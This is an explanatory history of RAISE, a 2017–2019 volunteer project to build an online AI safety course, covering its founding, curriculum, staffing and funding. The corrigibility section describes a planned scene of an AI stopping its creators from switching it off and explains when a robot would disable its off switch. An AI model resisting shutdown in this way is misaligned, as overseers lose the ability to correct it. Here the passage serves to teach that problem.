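# Road to AI Safety Excellence (RAISE): how the project began and what it set out to do

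## What was RAISE, and how did it begin as AASAA?

Road to AI Safety Excellence (RAISE) was a project to build an online course to train people to do AI safety research. Toon Alfrink, a bachelor's student in the Netherlands, announced it in June 2017 as AASAA, short for "Accelerating AI Safety Adoption in Academia". Volunteers wrote the first material, and a small paid team later took over. The first version of the course went online on 26 February 2019, according to GreaterWrong's list of posts for *Road To AI Safety Excellence*. RAISE stopped operating in June 2019, after two funders turned it down. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on AI developers, is unrelated.

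AI safety is research on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In 2017 Alfrink estimated that about 50 people were doing it. The people around RAISE worried most about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves so fast that nobody can control them. This is why they saw such high stakes in a plan for a set of lessons. *Road To AI Safety Excellence*, the project's page on the LessWrong wiki by Roy, Bloom and colleagues, calls a larger supply of researchers "crucial for the long-term survival of humanity".

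The project found most of its audience on LessWrong, a web forum about how to reason and decide better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, founded the forum in March 2009. According to the EA Forum, he added earlier blog posts to it, arranged in "sequences" for people to read in order. LessWrong's regulars often call themselves rationalists, and many of them share Yudkowsky's worry about AI. Many of RAISE's helpers and funders came from effective altruism (EA), a related movement whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways to do good.

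### Alfrink's position at the start

Alfrink, the founder, was studying AI and organised LessWrong meetups in Amsterdam. *RAISE post-mortem*, which Alfrink published on LessWrong in November 2019, gives the fullest account of the resources available at the start. Alfrink knew perhaps 20 rationalists in the Netherlands and had 10 to 15 hours a week to spare, but had no dedicated co-founder, no connection to funders of such work, and little technical understanding of AI safety, the subject of the course. Alfrink concluded that the project was "downright quixotic" under those circumstances.

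Alfrink included that list in a set of lessons addressed to a former self, under the advice to "start with capital", which meant contacts, expertise, experience and savings as well as money. Alfrink therefore had a reason to make the starting position look bleak, but most of the items are plain facts about a student's life, and there was little to gain from inventing them.

A reader of the post-mortem asked why, given all this, the project had seemed a good idea. Alfrink gave three reasons.

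The first was naivety about the work involved. Alfrink had once been a student assistant to a professor who planned an entire course in a meeting with the assistants the day before it began. Alfrink later saw why the comparison failed. That course already had a syllabus, and its subject was well understood and had clear boundaries, whereas AI safety in 2017 had neither advantage.

Alfrink then visited Berkeley, California, around the time the project started. People there were sharing a new forecast that the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and transforms the world, was only 15 years away. Alfrink felt there was no choice but to try something immediately, and later admitted to having been "a little bit too impressed by the fad of the day".

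Alfrink had expected a fairly simple project of limited scope, "not a full-blown charity", but each step that expanded it and drew in more resources had seemed logical at the time.

Alfrink also warned of being "not very good at knowing my true motivations", and people who explain a failed project two years later often make their reasons neater than they were. The first of the three reasons has support from the time. The wiki page, in a version whose list of tasks dates from 31 January 2018, ends by encouraging volunteers that the work "isn't hard", since one person at a university will often put a course together in a few weeks, and that the worst likely outcome was some wasted time and money on an unpopular course. This argument for joining draws on the student assistant's experience. The third reason fits the early record less well. A course on its own might count as a small project, but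 the announcement also proposed to change what universities teach.

### The announcement of June 2017

Alfrink published *Announcing AASAA* on LessWrong on 15 June 2017. GreaterWrong, another website for reading LessWrong's posts, lists it with 23 points from readers and 19 comments. Two days later, someone linked to it on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion website, in a comment under Sotala's *Cognitive Science/Psychology As a Neglected Approach to AI Safety* (2017). The commenter mentioned a new effort to bring people up to speed and asked whether anybody would supply "digested content" on psychology for it.

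The plan had two phases. In phase A, the project would rewrite AI safety research papers as explanations a learner could follow, and turn these into a massive open online course (MOOC) titled "Introduction to AI safety". In phase B, the organisers would use the finished MOOC as a proof of concept to convince universities to teach the subject themselves.

Each phase addressed a different group's problem. Phase A was for people who already felt the urgency. Alfrink had met intelligent people who would gladly have changed careers but could not find a way to reach research level, because they had to work alone from the original papers with nobody to answer their questions. Phase B was for students who had never heard of the field. Alfrink called academia "the giant unrelenting research machine that we don't use", and made a two-step argument for using it.

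The first step concerned students' exposure to AI safety. Most researchers build their careers in universities, where they typically come across various topics as students, pick the one that interests them most and stay with it. Alfrink found AI safety very interesting, and inferred that it was unpopular only because so few students encountered it. Alfrink expected that if universities introduced it early, a sizeable number of students would end up working in it.

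Second, Alfrink thought the field was still in an "innovator phase", in which people tolerated risk well and could manage without much guidance or support. It would be a mistake for these people to expect everyone else to be like them, an error Alfrink called the "typical mind fallacy" (assuming that other people's minds work like one's own). More cautious people would join only if an institution offered them a supporting structure, and universities already had one.

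Of the two steps, the second is the stronger. It needs only the modest assumption that many able people will not give up a secure career for an uncertain one, and it explains why a good set of lessons might not be enough. The claim about exposure rests on one student's experience. Students can hear about a subject and still avoid it, because it has few jobs, because no professor nearby can supervise a thesis in it, or because they do not believe in the danger. Alfrink seems to have noticed the weakness on the day of posting. Another copy on LessWrong, *Announcing AASAA* (2017), has the same date, no named author and no comments, and looks like an earlier draft. There the claim about students stands without qualification. In the version that readers discussed, Alfrink had added in brackets that "this is an assumption that should be checked". (The draft also describes innovators as "highly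 risk-averse", the opposite of what the argument needs. The later version has "risk-tolerant".)

Neither copy explains how a MOOC would persuade a university to teach AI safety. To add a subject, a department needs someone to teach it and a reason to prefer it to whatever it displaces, and an online course made by volunteers supplies neither. In the comments, one reader advised against trying to make mid-career professionals switch, and suggested recruiting talented people who were still at university or only a few years out of it. Alfrink agreed, and conceded that the "convince academics" part of the plan was "still a bit vague". Alfrink was unsure how new fields become fashionable in academia and asked how one would find out. For the time being the project would concentrate on the MOOC, which Alfrink called "plenty of value in itself".

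So within days, or at most weeks, of its announcement, phase B had no method. The discussion did produce one practical idea for getting into universities, which was to list safety topics suitable for a bachelor's or master's thesis. Somebody replied that research agendas already existed. The fair answer was that an outsider can hardly tell which problems on such an agenda are small enough for a bachelor's thesis. A list would have taken far less to produce than a course, and it would have reached students through the degrees they were already taking. But it would also have needed an experienced researcher to sort the problems, and Alfrink had none to call on in June 2017.

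### From AASAA to RAISE

Another commenter wanted a different name, or at least "AGI safety" in place of "AI safety". The commenter thought this would make clear that the worry went beyond the narrow AI systems of the day to artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with abilities as broad as a person's. Alfrink did not take up the suggestion, and the project's second name dropped the word "academia" but kept "AI safety".

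The record does not show exactly when or why the name changed. Soon after the announcement, a reader added the project to the LessWrong wiki under its full original name. The wiki page's list of tasks, dated 31 January 2018, told prospective content developers to write to an address that began with "raise", so the name changed at some point in the seven and a half months after the announcement. Alfrink edited the page heavily while it was in use, and seven of the ten latest edits in the history of LessWrong's *Road To AI Safety Excellence* are under the username toonalfrink. The page can reasonably be read as the founder's view of the project at the time, more than as an outsider's description.

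The aim had narrowed too. Roy and colleagues explain that the project had "originally targeted any student" but would now start with those who were "philosophically aligned". The prerequisites suggest what that meant. Besides mathematics and logic, students needed some philosophical background, for which the page lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky's sequences and the blog Wait But Why. Most people who had read these and wanted to take the course would already believe that advanced AI was dangerous. Persuading academics to model a course on this one was now only something that "could be" the next step.

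The project had in effect kept the audience of phase A and postponed that of phase B. This made sense for a small group, since students who aren't already convinced need convincing before they can be taught. But it gave up the larger of the two pools from which Alfrink had hoped to draw researchers.

A small change in wording shows the same shift. Much of the wiki page's statement of motives comes from the 2017 announcement, including the passage about innovators and the warning against expecting cautious people to make the move by themselves. In the announcement, that passage ends with the remark that academia can provide the support such people need. The wiki page omits this remark, and the only source of support it mentions is the project's own plans.

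### The turn against academia

Alfrink gave a different account of the founding when the group had finished a prototype lesson and was asking the public for money. In this account, the members of LessWrong Netherlands had sat down nine months earlier to think about how they could make a real difference to AI safety. They felt that academia was not fit to give the field the attention it deserved, so they decided to act themselves.

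This is hard to reconcile with the project's first name, Accelerating AI Safety Adoption in Academia. If the brainstorm came before the announcement, the group proposed to win over universities just after giving up on them. If it came afterwards, the project cannot have begun there. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because someone who thinks universities neglect a subject may want to change them for that reason. But while the project drew that conclusion in 2017, the fundraising appeal drew the opposite one. The surviving posts don't settle why the accounts differ. Perhaps the group's opinion of universities worsened while phase B stayed vague, and Alfrink then attributed the later opinion to the project's beginning. Or the Dutch group may never have agreed with its founder's announcement on this point.

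The appeal also described the project's ultimate goal as a campus, with the course as only a part of it. In response, a commenter asked why RAISE thought it best to help effective altruists change careers through introductory material, when it could make it easier for doctoral students in computer science to work on safety problems. The commenter also asked why RAISE would build a campus when academia already had an education system that the project could use. Alfrink himself had made roughly this second argument in June 2017.

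Alfrink replied that both approaches were valid, and that the answer was a first attempt and no official view of RAISE, since no official view existed yet. It contained these objections to universities:

- Degrees have a fixed length. A bachelor's degree takes three years whatever the field, although some fields plainly have more to teach than others. Students also get little personal attention and have to put up with petty punishments, which drive some of them away.
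- Students do not work much. Alfrink guessed at an average of 15 hours a week, on the basis of the Netherlands alone, and thought that 60 or more would suit the stakes.
- Academics have little reason to explain things well. They have to keep publishing, so most of them fall back on standard textbooks and old slides.
- Partly as a result, at least five years pass between leaving school and doing useful research. Alfrink's guess was that two would be about enough if people really tried, especially the most talented.

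Alfrink argued that the real problem was the effort needed to correct these faults, since any institution might have them. Alfrink saw academia as old, bureaucratic and full of entrenched interests, so someone could go through all the procedures and win over a few people but still change very little.

Much of this is guesswork, as Alfrink acknowledged. The point about explanation is the most solid of the four because it concerns what universities reward and does not depend on a figure. The study hours and the two-year estimate are one student's impressions. The two-year estimate is doubtful because the field expected newcomers to learn probability theory, decision theory, computability theory, logic and linear algebra before starting on AI safety.

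The cost of reform is an argument against phase B as Alfrink first conceived it, but a much weaker one against the commenter's proposal. A doctoral student in computer science already has a salary or a grant, a supervisor and several years of training, and nobody has to reform a university to give that student a good problem and a clear explanation of it. Alfrink also did not return to the best argument of the 2017 announcement, that cautious people need an institution behind them before they will change direction. If the universities were not going to be that institution, RAISE would have to provide the guidance, company and security itself, and at the time its first fundraising target was $30,000, to cover the coming year.

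## What shortage did the project want to fix, and what did it imagine building?

Alfrink thought the 50 or so researchers in AI safety were far too few. The announcement called the field "mostly talent-constrained", meaning that a lack of able people held it back more than a lack of money. Roy and colleagues make the same claim on the wiki page, but put the number of researchers at about 100.

At least one large funder also wanted more people working professionally on AI safety. In *Potential risks from advanced AI*, a talk on the strategy of the foundation Open Philanthropy, Daniel Dewey argued that things were much more likely to go well if, by the time transformative AI arrived, people had already spent years working full time on its dangers.

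Alfrink blamed the shortage on how hard it was to enter the field. People who got through the lonely study of original papers could still find that their work was not good enough to be useful or to earn a salary. Only those with a high tolerance for risk, or what Alfrink called a "perfect safety net", could take that chance.

Others had noticed the problem. Four months before the announcement, Raemon (2017), in *What Should the Average EA Do About AI Alignment*, asked what to tell people who were convinced that AI mattered but unsure whether they had the talent to help. (AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend.) Raemon described a common view that nobody could tell newcomers exactly what to do, because nobody knew. For those ready to learn a lot, Raemon suggested two study guides, one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute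 (MIRI), a research organisation closely associated with Yudkowsky, and one from 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity in the EA movement. Newcomers could therefore find out what to read, but had to make sense of it alone.

### Research debt

Alfrink called the field's papers "undistilled", and the announcement linked to *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay that explains the term. The essay compares learning a subject to research level with climbing a mountain. Each researcher who reaches the top adds a few stones, which makes the climb longer for the next one. People treat the climb as an "intellectual pilgrimage", though good tutorials and textbooks could make it much easier. Alfrink also compared the way into AI safety to a pilgrimage.

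Research debt is the explaining that researchers have left undone, which makes their work harder for everyone who comes later to understand. In *Distillation and research debt*, Lizka (2022) summarises it as including poor exposition, half-digested ideas and bad notation. Distillation is the work of fixing these problems.

The case for distillation is that an author explains an idea once, but every reader has to understand it separately. If N researchers all try to follow each other's work, each spends roughly a + bN in effort, where a is the effort of explaining their own ideas and b is the effort of understanding one colleague's. Putting more into a lowers b, which saves more effort as the group grows. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours in total. The saving is small in a field of 50 people, so RAISE's case depended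 on the learners it hoped to attract.

Olah and Carter also thought that distilling an idea could take as much effort and understanding as discovering it. The work was therefore not suited to "less skilled non-experts", and a single textbook author would be spread too thin. A commenter on the announcement agreed, saying that the best explanations came from researchers who did some explaining on the side, and suggested that MIRI might make its staff spend half their time on it. RAISE adopted the essay's account of the problem but, despite its warning, planned to rely on volunteers who were still learning the subject.

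### The evidence for a talent shortage

When a reader asked for evidence that the field was short of talent, Alfrink quoted a passage about funders from Benjamin Todd's *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (80,000 Hours, 2015). Alfrink admitted that the passage dated from November 2015 and asked to be told if it was out of date.

Todd reported that two university centres, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had won large grants and might not be able to fill all their posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had added the $1 million it thought necessary to fund the remaining good proposals. Todd also knew of other major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety researchers but thought there were too few good ones. Higher salaries would not help much, because the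 skills took years to learn and few people were interested.

This is reasonable evidence for 2015, though it is one person's account and most of the funders are anonymous. Part of the passage also counts against RAISE, because some funders doubted that the research could make any progress, and Todd thought the priority there was to prove them wrong. One strong result from an experienced researcher would have done more to persuade them than a class of beginners.

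80,000 Hours still held this view in 2017, when *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (Wiblin, 2017) described a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) offers some support from outside the organisation, reporting that spending rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to about $6.6 million in 2016. Some of the increase came from researchers who had left non-profits for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where they cost far more, so spending was probably growing faster than the number of people. But Raemon thought that MIRI, the largest technical group, seemed underfunded.

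The same figures give a rough check on Alfrink's 50. At the end of 2016, AI Impacts counted seven research fellows at MIRI, the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers at DeepMind, and around one each at OpenAI and Google Brain. That makes fewer than 15, but it leaves out university researchers and everyone working on strategy. Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on the problem. Somebody who answered the LessWrong question *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety* had counted 37 safety researchers in September 2018, not including MIRI's, and another 38 who worked on safety part time. With MIRI added, the full-time researchers alone come to somewhere near 50, and the whole group to more than 80. The announcement and the wiki page may therefore differ mainly in whom they count. (By 2025 the field had the equivalent of about 1,100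 full-time workers, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025).)

The reply to Alfrink's quotation was that top researchers might well be hard to find, but that many more PhD students might be good enough, since competition for PhD places seemed very strong. The commenter admitted that this was based on a single conversation.

Both observations can be true. Todd's article defines a cause as short of a particular type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would achieve much more than a donation equal to their salary. By this definition, a field can badly need one kind of person and have no use for most applicants. Todd made a similar point about science in general. Many researchers cannot get academic posts because funding is short, but many of the best can, and they produce far more than the average researcher.

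In a later article, *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, 80,000 Hours took some of the blame for the confusion. A typical hiring process accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants, so even an employer three times as keen to hire would reject at least 70%. A talent gap may even be a sign that most people cannot easily contribute. For AI, 80,000 Hours listed several kinds of people in short supply, including machine learning researchers who could do "field-defining work" and also understood AI safety.

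An online course could improve people's knowledge much more than their research ability. It might show a strong researcher why a safety problem is difficult, but it was unlikely to enable a keen beginner to start a new line of research. Wiblin suggested that people who could complete a PhD at one of the top 20 programmes in computer science or a similar subject might suit technical safety work. RAISE would have been most useful to people who had that ability and lacked only the knowledge. Alfrink had no figure for how many of the would-be career changers met this standard.

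### The path to 2020

Alfrink wanted entering the field to feel more like "It's a small world", the Disney boat ride that carries passengers gently from start to finish. This would require a tested path with signposts so that learners could measure their progress, other people around them so that the instinct to conform worked in their favour, and good explanations so that learning took little time and effort. These would have made the way in shorter, easier and less lonely, but they would not have provided a job at the end, which may well have been a cautious person's biggest worry.

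Roy and colleagues imagine the path in a scenario called "Becoming an AIS researcher in 2020" (AIS is AI safety). It starts with Tim Urban's article on superintelligence on the blog Wait But Why, which had hundreds of thousands of readers. At the end, readers who want to work on the problem find a link to a series of articles on the mathematics they need, such as computability theory (the study of what a computer can and cannot work out). Most students on technical degrees and some talented school leavers can follow the series. The last article congratulates them and links to the course.

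The course sets assignments that need no human marker but still give some idea of a student's ability. Occasionally an assignment includes an unsolved research problem. A "competent recruiter" looks through the answers and picks the most promising students. Everyone who finishes gets a certificate good enough to hang on the wall.

Students would also meet in person. Some local study groups already existed, but outsiders had no way to find them, so RAISE would keep a public list and help people host new ones.

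The mathematics series was the weakest part of this plan. RAISE wanted to put it on Arbital, a website whose creators had hoped it would succeed Wikipedia. Andreev (2015), in *Arbital*, described the site as a place for "crowdsourced, intuitive math explanations". But by 13 June 2017, two days before Alfrink announced the project, Arbital's developer had reported in *What's up with Arbital* that the mathematics explanations had failed because too few people would spend the time to write good ones. Arbital's team had approached forums and many individuals, and Yudkowsky had promoted the site.

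Arbital stayed online, and *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* records that the LessWrong team later moved its public content to their own forum. RAISE could have published its articles on Arbital, and the wiki page also allowed for recommending an existing course instead. Finding writers was the harder problem. Arbital had run short of people willing to write clear explanations without pay, and RAISE needed the same kind of people for a subject that far fewer understood.

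The recruiter was the only part of the scenario that dealt with what happened after the course. But a computer cannot easily mark an answer to an open problem, so the recruiter would have needed to judge original research, and the field lacked people who could do that.

### The planned curriculum

The course was to have three parts. One was agent foundations, which is mathematical work on idealised reasoning and decision-making and is closely associated with MIRI. Another was machine learning safety, which deals with systems that learn from data, as most modern AI does. The third was AI macrostrategy, which covers larger questions, such as how to prevent an arms race. The team had decided little else, except that agent foundations would include decision theory and corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off.

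When a commenter on the announcement asked how difficult the course would be, Alfrink did not yet know. Some parts of the field needed only algebra, others needed logic, machine learning or category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), and some had no mathematical form. Alfrink expected to "steal a solution" from other areas of applied mathematics that had the same problem.

The team planned to fit the teaching method to the material. A story would be enough for the basic alignment problem. The usual one is the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything people care about. Ideas that nobody had yet put into mathematics would need thought experiments. Technical results could be taught with full mathematical detail.

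The open problems were meant to make students think for themselves. In the example on the wiki page, students learn about two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, while evidential decision theory recommends the act one would be most pleased to learn one had chosen. The course presents the second as better but still flawed, then asks students to spend at least ten minutes looking for a theory without its flaws and to send in any useful idea. The exercise was unlikely to produce much new decision theory, but it would have given beginners early experience of research.

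Roy and colleagues also outline a sample unit on corrigibility and value learning, the problem of getting a machine to learn what people care about:

1. A preview of the unit.
2. An informal lecture on value learning, followed by assignments.
3. A five-minute fictional scene in which an AI agent keeps its creators from pressing its off-button.
4. An informal lecture on corrigibility.
5. A text that introduces the mathematics.
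6. A video of the lecturer solving example problems, followed by problems for the student.

The scene in the middle prepares students for the central difficulty of corrigibility. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Students would see this happen in a story before they saw it expressed in symbols. As an alternative, the team considered breaking the videos into very short pieces with questions in between, as Google did in a course on deep learning.

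### The campus

According to the fundraising appeal, the aim behind the campus was to help train new researchers "by whatever means necessary". RAISE's possible projects included a central online hub for study groups, an agency to measure people's talent for AI safety research and license them, and free housing for its best students at the EA Hotel. The hotel was a house in Blackpool, England, that gave free room and board to people working on effective altruism projects.

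These additions partly addressed the problem that the three original measures had not. Free housing would have made a year of study cheaper, and a respected licence might have helped an unknown graduate get hired. But employers would have respected the licence only if experienced researchers had endorsed it.

On the wiki page, the team hoped that a good course "might just double" the number of researchers. In the fundraising appeal, it wrote more cautiously of multiplying that number "by a significant fraction". Doubling the field would have meant finding 50 to 100 new researchers, depending on which of the project's figures one uses.

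Wiblin had estimated that the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century was between 1% and 10%, and that doubling the effort on safety would reduce this risk by about a hundredth. Doubling the effort would therefore have between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That would be a large benefit from a course made by volunteers, but the wiki page gives no estimate of how many people would start the course, finish it and go on to find paid research work.

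## How did volunteers build the course, and why did RAISE start paying people?

At the end of January 2018, 15 named people were working on the course, all of them volunteers. Roy and colleagues set out the main jobs for newcomers who wanted to help but did not know how:

| Role | Who held it | Minimum time per week | Understanding of AI safety required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full responsibility | Toon Alfrink, Veerle de Goederen, Remmelt Ellen, Johannes Heidecke, Mati Roy | 1 day | Superficial |
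| Content developer (paid) | Nobody | 2 days | Near-complete |
| Lecturer | Robert Miles | 1 day | Thorough |
| Study group member | 13 people | 4 hours | None |
| Software developer | Nobody | 2 days | Not stated |

"Full responsibility" meant doing whatever nobody else would. Three of the five leaders were also in the study group, as was Miles, who had a YouTube channel. If everyone had worked only the minimum hours for each role, the volunteers would have put in a total of about 100 hours a week, as much as two and a half full-time workers.

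RAISE also needed people for legal work, publicity and animation. The legal job was so vague that the volunteer's first task would be to write the job description. The team wanted an animator because it thought learners would trust a polished course to keep them on the right track, and nobody on the team could learn to animate quickly enough. The software developer would write programs to mark students' answers, and the quality of those programs would limit which questions the course could include.

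By the end of January, the team had changed its mind about who needed expertise. In an earlier version of the page, Roy and colleagues said that the people who wrote material needed a thorough understanding of the subject, while the "instructional designer" who planned the units needed only a moderate one. Under the new requirements, anybody could join the study group and write, and a content developer with near-complete knowledge would be responsible for quality. This made recruiting volunteers much easier, but it left most of the responsibility for accuracy with someone RAISE had not yet found.

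### From papers to lectures

The volunteers struggled to master a topic alone, just like the students they hoped to help. So they formed a study group to learn together and produce course material along the way.

Members began by summarising papers and talks. They turned the summaries into mind maps, which are tree diagrams of how a subject's ideas fit together, then chose a set of videos and drafted a script for each. About once a week, the content developer was supposed to go through a draft with Miles, who changed it to his liking before filming it. Miles used a lightboard, a transparent board that lets a lecturer write while facing the camera. Alfrink travelled to London to help him build it. At a separate meeting, members wrote exercises for each part of the finished lectures and tried out one another's. The best would go into the course.

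The group rebuilt each explanation, even though following the structure of the original papers would have saved time. It thought a good explanation gave readers shortcuts that the papers lacked.

Before the lightboard, the team had tried filming lectures in front of a small audience. The lecturer explained one idea in three to six minutes, and the testers rated how well they had understood it:

- 5: they could explain it to a class
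- 4: they could explain it to a friend
- 3: they got the gist but wanted more time with it
- 2: they had a superficial sense of what the lecturer probably meant
- 1: they were lost

The aim was for everyone to reach at least 3 from the lecture alone and at least 4 after the exercises. If an explanation fell short, the lecturer repeated it. The team learned at the first meeting that a second attempt was always better.

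The lightboard made filming easier to arrange, but the project lost its earlier testers as a result. The people who tried the exercises afterwards had already studied the topic together, so they were less likely to notice what would confuse a beginner.

The team also gave up hosting the course itself. It had spent a whole weekend installing edX, a free system for running online courses, on rented Amazon servers. It then switched to a platform for teaching statistics whose owners belonged to the EA movement and let RAISE use it for free.

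### The pilot lesson and the Off-Switch Game

The first unit was on corrigibility, and the group found nine papers on or near the topic. One reader of the fundraising appeal tried the pilot lesson and came away with a higher opinion of the project. The reader called the lesson a decent introduction to one of those papers, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which analyzes when a robot would let a person switch it off.

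In the model, the robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how good or bad the action would be.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Its choices then have these expected values:

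- **Acting at once:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- **Switching itself off:** 0.
- **Waiting for a well-informed human:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

Waiting is worth 4 more than the best alternative. The paper's main theorem gives the same answer, as the smaller of the expected benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off (6) and the expected harm it would risk by acting without asking (4). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human chooses rationally, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad.

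The robot benefits from waiting because it learns something about the action from the human's decision. It would learn nothing from a random shutdown. With a 50% chance of a random shutdown, waiting would be worth only 1, so the robot would do better to act.

The result therefore depends on how well the human chooses. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e* in this example and remains the best option if the human is wrong less than 40% of the time. But a robot that is certain the action is worth +10 has nothing to learn from the human, so any risk of a mistaken shutdown gives it a reason to disable the switch. That would sometimes be reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch.

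This paper uses a payoff table, a function for the human's behaviour and a formula for the difference in expected value, so shortening it isn't enough to explain it well. The scriptwriter has to find an example that makes the theorem easy to see and make its assumptions just as clear, because a student who remembers only that uncertain robots accept being switched off has learned something false.

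The team had chosen a result that researchers still build on. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves it again for a robot that learns from a person's stated preferences, where the person may find it hard to tell similar options apart. It also shows that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person values, and that the person gains nothing by lying about this.

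### Slow progress and high turnover

In its fundraising appeal, probably from March 2018, RAISE counted 9 summaries, 4 mind maps, 12 lecture scripts and 4 recorded presentations of papers. Alfrink shared the corrigibility material with a commenter but had not read all of it and did not vouch for every piece.

The pilot lesson had taken about three months, though the group had also done roughly 60% of the work for another six or seven lessons in that time. The team still expected to need about six more months to finish the material on corrigibility, and more than five years to cover all of AI safety. It wanted to complete each unit in at most three months and the whole course in at most two years.

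These estimates are consistent. At three months per unit, the team would finish eight units in two years. At nine months per unit, which is how long corrigibility was likely to take, the same eight units would take six years. But the team had finished only one lesson, which was not much to base a forecast on.

According to Alfrink's *RAISE post-mortem*, more than 80 volunteers signed up at the beginning, but the team could not get most of them to turn up consistently. RAISE blamed the high turnover on the lack of contracts. The leaders had to keep bringing in new volunteers, which took them away from other work, and they could not plan far ahead because they did not know how many people would attend. They also struggled to control quality because it took time to find out how good someone's work was.

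Turnover probably did more harm because the study group was open. Members who joined with no knowledge of AI safety had to learn a lot before they could write anything useful, and they had only about four hours a week. A volunteer who read half the papers on corrigibility and then left would have contributed almost nothing to the course. In a later list of lessons for a former self, Alfrink put "Don't rely on volunteers" first, but added that it would depend on the task and on people's incentives.

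### Asking for money

RAISE wanted $30,000 for the coming year. This would pay for a content developer two days a week, a software developer one day a week, Miles, and one of the managers, with $2,400 left for other costs. A second $30,000 would pay for three days a week shared among the management team, one day for an animator, and an extra day for each developer. Of that second sum, $1,200 would go to other costs and $28,800 to these six days of work a week. That comes to $24,000 a year for a full-time worker, which is low pay for a software developer or someone with a near-complete knowledge of AI safety.

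Two commenters said they had donated or were about to. But a LessWrong moderator moved the appeal off the front page, where the site did not allow announcements by organisations. The moderator worried that if newcomers immediately saw a request for money, they would suspect that everything else on the site was there to sell them something. Another reader objected that the rule would make it much harder to start new projects.

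RAISE gradually began paying people, sometimes with contributions from a couple of prominent AI safety organisations. It could afford about one full-time worker on a fairly low wage, and it never had more than two months' funds in hand. The team had hoped that paying people would leave more time for quality control, but it left Alfrink, the founder, with less. He spent nearly all his time on fundraising and other overheads while others wrote the lessons, so he could not review much of their work.

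After distilling the corrigibility papers, RAISE also asked outside researchers who knew a large part of the field to suggest a structure for that part of the course and papers for each section. To save the experts' time, it made reading the scripts optional. Reading the scripts would probably have been a better use of their time, because volunteers can put together a reasonable reading list from the references in a few good papers but are much less likely to notice that an explanation is wrong.

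### The prerequisites track

In spring 2018 RAISE took on another course, a guide to the mathematics behind AI safety that Erik Istre and Trent Fowler had built in 2015 and then abandoned. The two agreed to revive it with RAISE, giving the project at least 20 weeks of material. Toon, Veerle and colleagues explained in *Soon* that the plan was to cover 20% of a bachelor's degree and teach 80% of the relevant concepts.

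Each module assigned sections of existing textbooks and added some exercises. The first, *Fundamentals of Formalisation level 1*, covered basic logic, including truth tables and methods of proof. Students who thought they already knew the subject could test themselves by skipping to the "challenges" at the end. The challenges were not finished when the module came out, and the team soon decided to publish every two weeks instead of every week.

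Modules like these needed far less writing than the main course because the textbooks contained most of the explanations. They were also less distinctive. One reader pointed out that plenty of resources already covered logic and computability, but that there was no good resource for the hard part of AI safety, working out which questions to ask.

The new track also split the small team's effort. When someone asked how it related to the main course, a team member replied, "We're currently doing 2 things at once", and said the track had been "too good to pass up".

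The team published seven levels in about four months, then worked on improving them from August 2018. Level 1 had required 45 pages of reading and could take a beginner ten hours. In the February 2019 instalment of RAISE's *AI Safety Prerequisites Course*, the team announced that it had split this level into smaller parts and put problems and solutions into the lessons. It was still looking for volunteers who could check proofs.

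The March instalment of RAISE's *AI Safety Prerequisites Course* added three levels on recursion and computability. A reader found the curriculum sparse, with topics from the first two years of a typical computer science degree, and doubted that it would prepare anyone for the kind of work MIRI did. A full-time content developer answered that the main course should eventually give students almost the same understanding as reading the papers. Early statistics suggested that the course would also be quicker than finding and reading them, but the team was still testing this. The developer said RAISE was also trying to build up from the prerequisites "because why not".

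### The EA Hotel and the 2019 lessons

About a year after the project began, RAISE set up a content team at the EA Hotel, and its workforce grew to the equivalent of about four full-time people. Alfrink remembers production rising sharply.

RAISE could afford this because living at the EA Hotel was cheap. The hotel later calculated that it could house and feed a resident for under £6,000 a year, roughly a third of the full-time pay in RAISE's budget at the exchange rates of the time. Four residents therefore cost about a third more than one full-time worker, and the hotel covered part of that as a sponsor.

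The new staff were committed but still learning. In early 2019 the EA Hotel described Davide Zagami, who led the content work, as a computer engineering graduate teaching himself AI safety. Hoagy Cunningham, who had a degree in politics, philosophy and economics, was adapting existing articles and adding exercises. Alfrink was also helping to manage the hotel part time. But the arrangement gave the team better feedback, because Linda Linsefors, a resident and former MIRI intern, lived in the same house as most of them and commented on the course as they wrote it.

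At the end of February 2019, RAISE announced two series of regular lessons and advised students to set aside a full day a week for each:

- **Inverse reinforcement learning** is a way for a machine to work out what someone wants from how they behave. The team distilled this series from papers itself. The opening lesson dealt with the problem that many different goals can explain the same behaviour.
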